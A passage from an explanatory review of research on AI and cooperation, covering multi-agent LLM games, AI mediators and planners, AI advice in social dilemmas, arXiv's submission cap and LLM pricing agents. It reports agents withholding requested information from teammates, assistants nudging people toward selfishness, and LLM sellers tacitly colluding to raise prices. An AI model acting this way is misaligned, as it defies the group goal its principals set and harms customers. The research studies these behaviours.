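The differences between the last three rows could be due to chance. Taking turns worked far better than talking, and cost less. Turn-taking is a simple institution, much like the one Valencia's farmers use when water is low, but it would be far too slow for a thousand agents. Messages seemed to help more on tasks where the two pieces of work only had to fit together. The success rate on those tasks was 57% without messages and 77% with the best arrangement, compared with 86% for a single agent.

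A low score in such tests could mean that agents can't help each other or that they won't. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a test that separates the two. Ten agents have tasks that need several pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. An agent loses nothing by sending a piece, and it keeps a copy. All the agents have instructions to maximise the group's total revenue.

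OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a perfect team would, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. The researchers then automated each half of the job separately. When software answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for what it needed and finish its tasks. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Its agents mostly did not send the requested information, even though sending it had no downside for them. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% on the same test.

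o3-mini dropped from 50% to 17% when requests were automatic. This is odd, because it had answered 95% of requests when its agents made them themselves. General capability was almost unrelated to performance across the eight models, though eight is a small sample. Models that held back information did better when the sender received a small bonus.

### How instructions change the results

The instructions in these experiments differed too much for a comparison by date to show that AI agents are becoming less cooperative. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents no goal, Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points, and Yadav and colleagues told them to maximise the group's. These differences may also be part of the reason why the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which draws partly on tests of models as old as GPT-4, still describes language models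 as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma.

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, varied the instructions within a single game. It is nearly the same ten-round game that Hurlstone and colleagues used to study climate thresholds, again with six players who start with 40 units each. Here the target is always 120 units, and the researchers varied the chance that a group loses everything it has left if it misses the target. An equal share is 20 units per player, so reaching the target is worthwhile for the group as a whole only if that chance is above 50%.

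Four of the five models paid in about 20 units whether the risk was 10% or 100%. Human groups in the original experiment responded more to the risk, reaching the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%. Four of the AI models also paid when there was no risk and paying helped nobody. So agents that share the burden equally may only be following a habit, and their equal sharing should not be taken as evidence that they understand the problem or care about each other.

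Huynh and colleagues also tested the effect of adding one sentence telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's payments fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 20 to 1.4. Both still paid about 20 units when the risk was only 10%. GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that clearly responded to the size of the risk, paying about 8 units at 10% and 20 at 90%.

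One agent's habits can also make a group fail. Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the tenth. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when a Qwen agent replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might run in large numbers, and none of the experiments in this section used the strongest models available at the end of 2026. The trend in agents' understanding of such games is clearer than the trend in their cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a game in which cooperating is always the best choice, even for a selfish player. Models from around 2024 cooperated only about 60% of the time, whereas Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 always cooperated.

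In the main experiment, the models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program, so the results show what the models respond to but not how AI agents treat each other. The three newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and in 18% with one that tried to exploit them. They also cooperated more with a partner that had a good reputation. An image of a smiling or angry face after each round had little overall effect on them, although it had clearly swayed the older models.

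The newer models differed most in the last round, when a player can defect without retaliation. Against a generous partner, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but if the partner had a bad one, its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expression. Anyone who knows which model they are playing could exploit these differences, for example by defecting against Claude in the last round or by defecting one round before GPT-5.2 does.

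## Whether AI help makes people cooperate more

People still make decisions such as how many mackerel a fleet may catch, even if AI increasingly helps them. In experiments with human players, AI help has sometimes raised cooperation and sometimes lowered it, depending mostly on the AI's role. So far, AI systems that set the rules of a game have raised cooperation much more than those that advise players.

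### Advice

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026), 1,283 people played a game about preventing a flood, in groups of five for five rounds. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and could put any number of them into a common fund. If the fund reached 30 tokens, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had an 80% chance of losing it all.

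A player who gives a fair share of 6 tokens keeps 4. If the group would miss its target without those 6, the player should give them, because keeping all 10 would leave only 2 on average. But a player who expects the other four to give more than 24 in total can safely give less than 6.

In some groups, each player chose a contribution, chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then change the contribution. Some assistants were told to argue for giving more and others for giving less. The personalised versions were also given questionnaire results showing whether a player tended to care about other people's earnings. To encourage giving, they talked to cooperative players about duty and to self-interested ones about protecting their own money.

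| Assistant | Average contribution | Rounds in which the group reached its target, out of 5 | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 | $0.68 |
| For giving more | 6.62 | 4.29 | $0.72 |
| For giving more, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 | $0.71 |
| For giving less | 5.62 | 2.54 | $0.54 |
| For giving less, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 | $0.49 |

Personalised encouragement raised contributions most in the first round. The effect soon faded, even though players kept chatting with the assistant in every round. Over the whole game, the encouragement raised the average contribution by about a quarter of a token. The personalised assistant that argued for giving less lowered it by 0.89 of a token, more than three times as much, and its effect lasted until the end.

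The selfish assistants typically asked players to give 2 or 3 fewer tokens, while the others asked for about 1 more, so the result doesn't establish that people are three times easier to persuade to be selfish. Players without an assistant also gave slightly more than a fair share, and any tokens beyond a group total of 30 are wasted. The gap might be smaller in a game where every extra token helps.

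One player told the assistant that the fund had reached 31 last time with a contribution of 8, so 7 might still leave it at 30. That is correct if nobody else cuts their contribution, but if all five players give 1 less, the fund ends at 26. The selfish assistants gave this kind of advice to everyone in the group, which is why their users ended up with less money than people who had no assistant.

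Møller and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, assistants that filled gaps in players' knowledge or helped them think strategically had little or no effect on cooperation. One would expect this result if the players already understood the problem but lacked a reason to act on it.

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice use one that hasn't been instructed to argue for either side. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, asked two ordinary models 100 times each what to do in the public goods game with 20 tokens. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and giving everything 54 times. A group's success could therefore depend on which chatbot its members use. However, in an experiment by Jobu Babin and Chauhan, which Atella-Suri and Kube summarise, AI advice raised contributions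 to a public good, though less than advice from people did.

### Rules

Whoever sets the rules of a game can sometimes end a dilemma without persuading anyone. If the experimenter in the public goods game divided the pool in proportion to contributions instead of equally, each player would get back 1.6 tokens for every token they put in, and even a selfish player would put in all 20. This only works if the rule-setter can withhold the benefit from people who don't contribute.

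Researchers at Google DeepMind have used AI to search for such rules. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a system to divide the returns from a group investment in a way that most players would vote for. Its rule partly made up for unequal starting wealth and penalised free riders.

The next project, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), involved 4,952 people and a common-pool resource. Four players depend on a pool of 200 units. Each round, a manager hands out some of the pool, and each player decides how much to return and keeps the rest as earnings. Returned units grow by 40%, though the pool can never hold more than 200. If the manager gives each player 50 units and everyone returns about 36, the pool refills and each player can keep about 14 every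 round. But a player who returns nothing keeps all 50 that round.

The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate people who had played the game. An AI manager then practiced on these networks, learning by trial and error how to get the highest total earnings. 40 groups of real people then played 40 rounds with the AI manager, and 120 other groups played under three simpler rules.

When the manager shared everything equally, free riders received as much as everyone else, and only 5% of the games lasted all 40 rounds. Sharing half equally and half in proportion to what players had returned raised this to 30%. A fully proportional rule raised it to 60%, but never with all four players still taking part. A player who returned nothing in one round received nothing in the next, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin.

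With the AI manager, 65% of the games lasted, and in more than half of these all four players were still active. The researchers reported total earnings about 150% higher than under the best of the simpler rules. The AI manager typically shut free riders out for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally when the pool was full. The small fines in Castellón were similarly lenient.

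Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates this behaviour. It shares a full pool equally, but if the pool falls to 180 units, it shares only about 10% equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. In a second experiment, this rule produced about as much as the AI manager, with less inequality. Players thought it was fairer and preferred it. The comparison favoured the simple rule, because the researchers explained that rule to players but deliberately said little about how the AI manager worked. A retrained AI manager later produced somewhat more than the simple rule, but again with more inequality.

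So people may be able to benefit from an AI system without letting it manage a shared resource. They could use it to find a good rule and then run the rule themselves, much as the fishers of Alanya ran their lottery.

The benefit also lasted throughout another experiment, in which groups played three games in a row, each about 27 rounds long. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI manager and fell under the proportional rule.

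However, players in these games could only use what the manager gave them. Koster and colleagues point out that in the usual version of the problem, people draw freely from the pool. An AI manager for the mackerel fishery could announce excellent quotas, but a fleet that disliked its quota could still exceed it.

### Choosing who deals with whom

An AI planner can also help with less power than this. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) put people in networks of 16 for 15 rounds. A player who cooperated paid 5 cents for each neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. After every round, the planner suggested links to make or break, and players could refuse.

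| How the network changed | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|
| No changes | 42.8% |
| Random suggestions | 57.0% |
| Suggestions that group cooperators together | 61.2% |
| Suggestions from the AI planner | 77.7% |

Across all the groups, cooperation started at about 70%, and only the AI planner raised it above that level. Earlier methods had mostly tried to separate cooperators from defectors. The AI planner instead tended to leave defectors with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated. In later rounds it recommended cutting more of the links between cooperators and defectors.

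Defectors never earned less on average than cooperators under this planner, so money alone can't explain why so many people cooperated. The planner may have worked by surrounding conditional cooperators with people who cooperated. As in the study of the shared pool, a simple rule copied from the AI worked as well as the AI when the researchers tried it on 14 new groups.

These players could stop helping a neighbour by cutting the link. Firms can similarly choose their trading partners, but a country can't exclude its neighbours from the benefits of a stable climate.

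### Mediation

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented in *Science* in 2024. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through free discussion. It works roughly like this:

1. Each member of a group writes down an opinion on some question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
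2. A language model drafts several statements that might speak for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write a better one.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements, which included dissenting views rather than just siding with the majority. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that the system got better ratings than human mediators in a large British study. According to the same paper, the system saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back for the next round.

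These results measure how much people like a statement. Endorsing a statement requires no sacrifice, unlike doing your part in a social dilemma. The three neighbours who need a flood wall could all endorse a statement that the street needs the wall and that everyone should pay a fair share, even if one of them planned not to pay. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate game also gave up nothing by making pledges, and most broke them when the threshold was vaguest.

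The way the Habermas Machine chooses statements may even work against useful commitments. It is designed to pick the draft that people are most likely to endorse, and those who would have to pay the most will probably prefer a vague draft to one that specifies who pays how much. Its users also write to the machine instead of to each other, so they can't exchange promises as the players in Ostrom's laboratory commons did.

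A group statement could still help where people mainly need assurance that others will cooperate, as in a stag hunt. It could also help a group prepare to negotiate. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) suggests that the system could list what a group agrees and disagrees about, and members could then settle the disagreements by voting or bargaining. The mackerel states would probably have few disagreements to list, but how to divide the fish would be a very large one.

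An earlier experiment also found that AI can improve a conversation without changing what people want. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a heated online political discussion an assistant that suggested how to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let their opponents speak. Neither changed their position on the policy.

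### Partners

People often cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues that separated the effect of a partner's behaviour from the effect of what people believe the partner is. Participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to others. The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the researchers told participants they were playing with a bot.

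That result came from an older kind of bot, and two experiments from 2026 found no such penalty. If it held more generally, it would be awkward for anyone who wants AI to be both helpful and honest about being AI.

In the first, *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each group had three people and a bot, which the researchers described as either a human or an AI. Contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and fell to between 30 and 40, whichever label the bot had. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 5 tokens. People's contributions depended more on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round than on the label.

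The bot's behaviour didn't make a clear difference either. In some groups it always gave everything, in some it matched the group's average, and in others it gave nothing. Even the bot that always gave everything didn't stop the decline. Players saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell how much each of the others had given. People might respond more strongly, in either direction, to an AI member whose contributions they could see. Mutzner and colleagues also cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people did cooperate less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Closing that gap took both rewards and punishments.

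Talking to an AI partner can make a large difference to how much people cooperate. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

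As in the repeated games that Tewolde and colleagues gave AI agents, even a selfish player should cooperate with a partner that responds to defection with lasting defection. Here, cooperating earns an expected 150 points, compared with 105 for defecting at once. The player only needs to know that the AI will respond this way.

Without communication, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat before the first round raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. The effect didn't fade over the seven games. People who could chat before every round cooperated with the AI slightly more than others did with a human partner, though that difference was no longer clear by the last three games. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

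These results are encouraging, but talking should help in a game like this one. It had only two players, and each could punish the other by no longer cooperating. We can't tell from the results whether a chat with an AI would keep one of 10,000 residents from free riding.

### Delegates

Krier's proposal depends on people acting through AI agents, which may change how others treat them. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) studied 2,234 people who played in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, at least two of the three had to agree on how to divide 12 points. A deal could include the third player or leave them with nothing. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI to the others in their group.

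In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less than other players, averaging £0.73 per round compared with £0.88. They were left out of deals slightly more often, but most of the gap came from receiving smaller shares in the deals they joined. The gap hardly changed over the ten rounds, and it was about the same whether the researchers described the AI as acting on behalf of a person (£0.15) or independently (£0.16).

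Someone who sends an agent to bargain could therefore lose money even if the agent bargains as well as its owner would. This might slow adoption at first. But the disadvantage came mainly from being represented by AI when others were not. In groups where everyone had the AI label, players earned £0.77, only slightly less than the £0.81 in groups where nobody had it.

Delegation can also change what people ask for. Yasseri and colleagues cite one study in which delegating to artificial agents made people more prosocial under some conditions, and another in which it made dishonesty easier. A machine may carry out an instruction that a human representative would refuse. To steal water, Ostrom's irrigators had to open the gate themselves, with a neighbour standing nearby. Telling an agent to get as much water as possible would probably feel less like stealing.

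Atella-Suri and Kube summarise experiments by Dvorak and colleagues in which AI took over the decisions of one of two players. Trust, fairness and cooperation fell when the other player knew this, but not when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI.

### When others may be using AI

Atella-Suri and Kube found that uncertainty about whether others are using AI can also do harm. They compared two groups of about 80 people in Germany who were not allowed to use AI themselves. One group knew that the ban applied to everyone, while the other knew that some fellow players might be consulting AI.

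They first played the public goods game with 20 tokens, once. People who knew that nobody could use AI gave an average of 9.53 tokens. Those who thought others might be using it gave 7.39, or 22% less. (The paper gives the difference as 29%, which is how much higher the larger figure is than the smaller one.)

Then they played a game with much the same payoffs as the stag hunt. Each of four people could put up to 20 hours into a joint project, but the result depended only on the smallest contribution. Each player earned 32 coins if everyone put in 20 hours, and kept 20 coins if nobody put in any. A player who put in all 20 hours while another put in none ended with nothing.

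The researchers had expected the possibility of AI advice to help in this game, since a clear-headed player can see that everyone does best by putting in the full 20 hours. Instead, the average fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4. The players may have been right to put in less. When the researchers asked for advice, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended putting in nothing in 81 cases out of 100, although Gemini 3 Fast recommended the full 20 hours in 95.

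People who thought others might be using AI also felt less close to them. In the public goods game, they expected others to give only slightly less, but they thought others would consider 6.6 tokens an appropriate contribution, rather than 8.6. The share of conditional cooperators didn't fall, although those cooperators responded less strongly to what others gave.

Both drops in cooperation only just pass the usual test of statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating with more people. Each game was also played only once. Over many rounds, people might discover that their AI-assisted neighbours are no more selfish than anyone else and become more willing to cooperate. Or conditional cooperators might respond to the lower starting point by giving less and less, as they did in the example where one free rider led the other three to cut their contributions.

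### From half an hour to several years

Most of these experiments took less than an hour, and the players were strangers who would probably never meet again. In the flood game, they could earn a bonus of at most $2.50. The farmers of Valencia depend on the same canal and the same neighbours all their lives. They have far more reason to protect their reputations than the players did, but also far more to gain from finding a weakness in an AI system's rules.

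The length of an experiment matters less for some results than for others. A rule that makes free riding unprofitable should keep working as long as someone enforces it and nobody finds a way around it, but persuasion seems to lose much of its effect within minutes. An AI adviser that people consult for years might build trust that a stranger in a game can't, but the flood game gives no reason to expect this.

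Short experiments can also miss a gradual loss of the habits that cooperation depends on. Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Realism drives interpersonal reciprocity but yields to AI-assisted egocentrism*, had 120 pairs of people steer cars towards each other in a game of Chicken, using either remote-controlled robot cars or virtual ones. Automatic steering and the realism of the physical cars both helped people do better, but realism encouraged drivers to take turns giving way, while automatic steering led them to look after themselves. Measuring only how well the pairs performed would have missed this difference.

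Both teams that trained AI planners tested their findings on new groups, and the copied rules held up. But most of the work on AI planners comes from Google DeepMind, as does the Habermas Machine, so independent replications would be especially useful. Studies of the machine penalty come from more varied teams, and their results still conflict across games.

The lack of field trials is a bigger gap. None of these experiments involved a real fishery, forest or irrigation canal. Han and colleagues list the link between short experiments and long-term behaviour as an open question. Hirokazu Shirado, who led the driving study, has a project from 2024 to 2026 that aims to check laboratory findings against real-world AI applications, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Addressing Collective Action Problems With Machine Intelligence*.

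A good trial might follow a few dozen irrigation groups through several dry seasons. Half could use an AI system to suggest water rotas and penalties, which the farmers would be free to change. The researchers would count water thefts and the people who turned up to repair the canal, then remove the system and keep counting both.

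## How AI can make coordination harder

Most of the experiments in the last section fixed how often each player could act, and counted only the players' own earnings. Outside the laboratory, AI can make an action take so little effort that people overload a system they share. It can also help a few sellers cooperate at their customers' expense.

### A flood of papers

arXiv is a website where researchers, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before peer review. Volunteers check the submissions, and every paper uses up some of their time. For years nobody had to ration that time strictly. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few people who went well beyond it.

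Suppose an extra line on a CV is worth ten hours of a researcher's time. If a thin paper takes 80 hours to write, nobody will write it just for the CV. If AI cuts the work to two hours, the paper becomes worth writing. The researcher has no reason to count the 15 minutes a volunteer spends checking it, just as Hardin's herders ignored the damage their extra cows did to everyone else's grazing.

Monthly submissions to arXiv took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets that month. Some of the increase is good research that AI has made faster. But Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many poor papers, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a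 result (quoted in Gault, 2026).

From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three active at once. It still received a record 42,152 submissions that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

That doesn't show that the limit failed, because October has one more day than September. Submissions per day rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of almost 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed growth a little, but one month is too short to tell. The total also doesn't show whether the papers got better.

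Limiting how many papers each person can submit doesn't limit the total, though. About 21,000 people could have made all of October's submissions at two papers each. The rule also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit.

### What effort used to show

Effort can do more than keep numbers down. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed how a costly action can reveal something about the person who takes it. Suppose a well-tailored application letter improves a freelance programmer's prospects by an amount worth $5. A strong programmer understands the job at once and spends $3 worth of time on the letter. A weak one has to read up first and spends $12 worth. Only the strong one bothers, so the letter is useful evidence even to an employer who doesn't care about letters.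 This works when

cost to a strong applicant < gain from the letter < cost to a weak applicant

If AI can write a cover letter in seconds, strong and weak applicants both need almost no effort to produce one, and everyone sends one. Employers then can't use the letter to tell which applicants are strong. Krier counts lower transaction costs as a gain, but in this case the effort of writing the letter made it believable.

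In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied application letters on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Before language models became common, a letter one standard deviation better tailored to a coding job helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote better-tailored letters were also more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

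Galdin and Silbert estimated the damage by building a model of the earlier market and removing the letters from it. Employers in the simulation hired workers from the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Strong workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when they could compete only on price. The total gain to workers and employers fell by just 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time on letters.

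The effect on the website was milder. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million bids from the months around April 2023, when Freelancer.com gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes the letter in one click. The link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, since employers couldn't tell which were which, so people who still wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of doing so. Similarly, in Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment, the possibility that others were using AI was enough to lower giving.

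Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. One reason may be that letters lost only about half their value as evidence, while the simulation removed them completely. Employers also began to rely more on workers' reputation scores. These may be a poor substitute for letters, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and other visible characteristics explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Relying on reputation also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they don't have one yet.

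### Putting a cost back

AI can read submissions as well as write them, which can help with the flood. arXiv describes its limit as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. But faster reading doesn't help if the text no longer indicates quality. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well each letter fitted the job. An employer could do the same, but a high score would no longer identify the strong programmers.

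A better approach is to ask for work that is valuable whether a person or an AI produced it. An employer can pay three applicants to do a small piece of the job. A mathematics website can ask for a proof that a computer can check, although this only establishes that the result is correct, not that it is interesting.

Platforms can also charge applicants a fee. Freelancer.com gave free members 6 bids a month, while $4.99 bought 50 and $8.95 bought 100. Few people are discouraged by a fee of about 9 or 10 cents a bid, and the average job in Cui and colleagues' data still drew 51 bids. Weak and strong applicants also pay the same flat fee, so it limits the number of bids without helping employers identify the good applicants.

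A refundable deposit could do both. Suppose each applicant pays the website $10 and gets it back if the employer judges the application serious. A strong programmer with an 80% chance of a refund expects to lose $2, and a weak one with a 20% chance expects to lose $8. If a chance at the job is worth $5 to each, only the strong programmer applies. The website would have to make sure that employers gained nothing by refusing refunds, and $10 is a lot of money for freelancers in some countries.

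A quota has a similar effect, because someone with two chances will save them for what matters most. Since 2006 the American Economic Association has let each new economist signal special interest to only two employers. arXiv's quota may also make people more careful, since rejected papers count towards it. Avasthi (2026) objects that the quota ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight may have five good papers in a month, but the quota limits that researcher as much as someone with five bad ones.

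Penalties are easier on honest users. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a year's suspension from arXiv if there is "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist, that they submitted unchecked AI output. Authors who use AI and check the result aren't penalized. But the rule doesn't penalize authors for trivial papers either, and better models will probably leave fewer obvious mistakes in those papers.

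Limits and suspensions depend on knowing who is submitting, because a person with ten accounts could send in 20 papers a month. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, even if they have an academic email address. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make it cheaper to verify identities, which would help enforce limits and suspensions.

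Congestion of this kind looks much easier to manage than overfishing. arXiv could introduce its limit in a day because it runs the website and can turn people away. Congestion will be harder to manage in systems that have to hear everyone, such as public consultations and courts.

### How sellers learn not to undercut each other

AI can also do harm by making cooperation work too well. In the market that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used for their experiments, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Each firm's sales in a round are

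sales = 100 × x / (x + y + 1), where x = e^(4 × (2 − own price)) and y is the same expression with the rival's price

The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. The formula gives these profits:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The Nash equilibrium price in a single round is 1.47, which is also the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. The firms face a social dilemma because both do better at 1.92 than at 1.47, but either can gain about 7 by cutting its price from 1.92 to 1.66.

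If the firms compete again, the threat of punishment can keep prices up. A firm that expects its rival to respond to a price cut by going back to 1.47 can expect to gain about 7 once and then lose about 11 in each round of punishment, so even one round makes the cut unprofitable. Managers who agreed on such a plan would be breaking the law in most countries.

Pricing software can arrive at prices above the competitive level without any agreement between firms. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed this with Q-learning, a fairly old method in which a program estimates what each possible price will earn in the long run, given recent prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries another at random and corrects its estimates. Two such programs, each learning only from prices and profits, settled above the competitive price. When one cut its price,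 the other responded with cuts of its own, which faded over several rounds. Nobody had programmed them to do this. But they needed a long and costly period of training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them.

### Language models as sellers

Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two copies of a model set prices for 300 rounds. Each copy saw the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation, and the copies couldn't exchange messages.

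GPT-4 agents whose instructions simply stressed profit earned close to monopoly profits. When the instructions also included a reminder that lower prices usually sell more, other agents charged less, but still more than the competitive price. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Price | Profit per firm | Profit above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive level | 1.47 | 22.3 | – |
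| GPT-4, with the reminder | 1.69 | 28.6 | 28% |
| GPT-4, with the reminder and told to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 28.3 | 27% |
| GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.2 | 22% |
| Monopoly level | 1.92 | 33.7 | 51% |

Telling agents to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, although it should make undercutting more attractive because the punishment comes later. The agents given this instruction mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often.

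The agents' notes affected their prices. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the GPT-4 games and replaced the plans in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by about 0.04 on average. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by the same amount.

Language models have also colluded in other kinds of market. In another experiment by Fish and colleagues, two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, which should drive the price up to that value. When told that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value, at the seller's expense. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between themselves.

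### Is it really collusion?

The evidence that these agents punish price cuts is weaker than their high prices suggest. Among the GPT-4 agents that charged most, when one agent cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own by only about 0.01 in the next round. Even if the first agent kept its price down, that estimate implies the other would cut by only about 0.02 in total, far too little to make undercutting unprofitable. The agents may react more strongly to large cuts than this average shows, but when Fish and colleagues matched an agent with the reminder about lower prices against one without it, the agent with the reminder charged less and earned more.

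So prices may have stayed high partly because neither agent discovered that undercutting would be profitable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports a similar explanation for the older algorithms, which may explore too little and give up on good strategies too early. If this is right, more capable agents might compete harder. GPT-5.2 did obtain less of the possible gain than GPT-4 had with the same instructions. Its agents were not holding steadily to a shared price, because two firms that both charged its average price of 1.79 in every round would have earned about 32 each, and its agents earned 27. But a more capable agent might also learn to punish undercutting properly, which would make high prices much harder to bring down. Results from one newer model in one market can't show which effect is stronger.

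The market was also very simple, with two sellers, no new entrants, and customers modeled by a formula. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when demand was random or one firm had a better product, but they did not test whether collusion survives among ten sellers or when a new firm can enter and undercut the others.

There is also some evidence of algorithmic collusion in real markets. Hadfield and Koh cite German petrol stations as an example. Fish and colleagues cite research in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, although AI could also raise markups without collusion, by better judging what customers will pay. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI pricing tools. AI agents in real markets may also be able to talk to each other, and in a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs, language models used messages to collude.

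A model's assurance that it won't collude may not prevent any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT in 2024 whether it would lead a merchant into a cartel, it said no. A US Justice Department official warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a regulator has little to prosecute without an agreement or an incriminating message. Hadfield and Koh add that a company selling pricing agents could profit from making agents that keep prices high, because every seller in the market would want one.

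### Counting the people outside

Raising both prices from 1.47 to 1.92 increases the two firms' combined profit by about 23 per round. By the same formula, it costs their customers about 39, so firms and customers together lose about 16.

Tewolde and colleagues scored AI agents by the share of the possible gain from cooperation they obtained. On that measure, GPT-5.2's sellers would score 43% and a perfect cartel would score 100%. A higher score is good only if it covers everyone the game affects, and in a pricing game it leaves out customers' losses.

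Restraint among rivals can help outsiders as well as hurt them. When mackerel fleets keep to a quota, customers get less fish now, probably at a higher price, but can still buy mackerel in ten years. If competing AI developers agreed to slow down, the public might lose some useful products but avoid some serious risks. Each case requires weighing what outsiders gain against what they lose. Researchers who test AI agents for cooperation could do this by adding a customer to the game and subtracting the customer's losses from the agents' score.

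## Whether AI can make agreements hold

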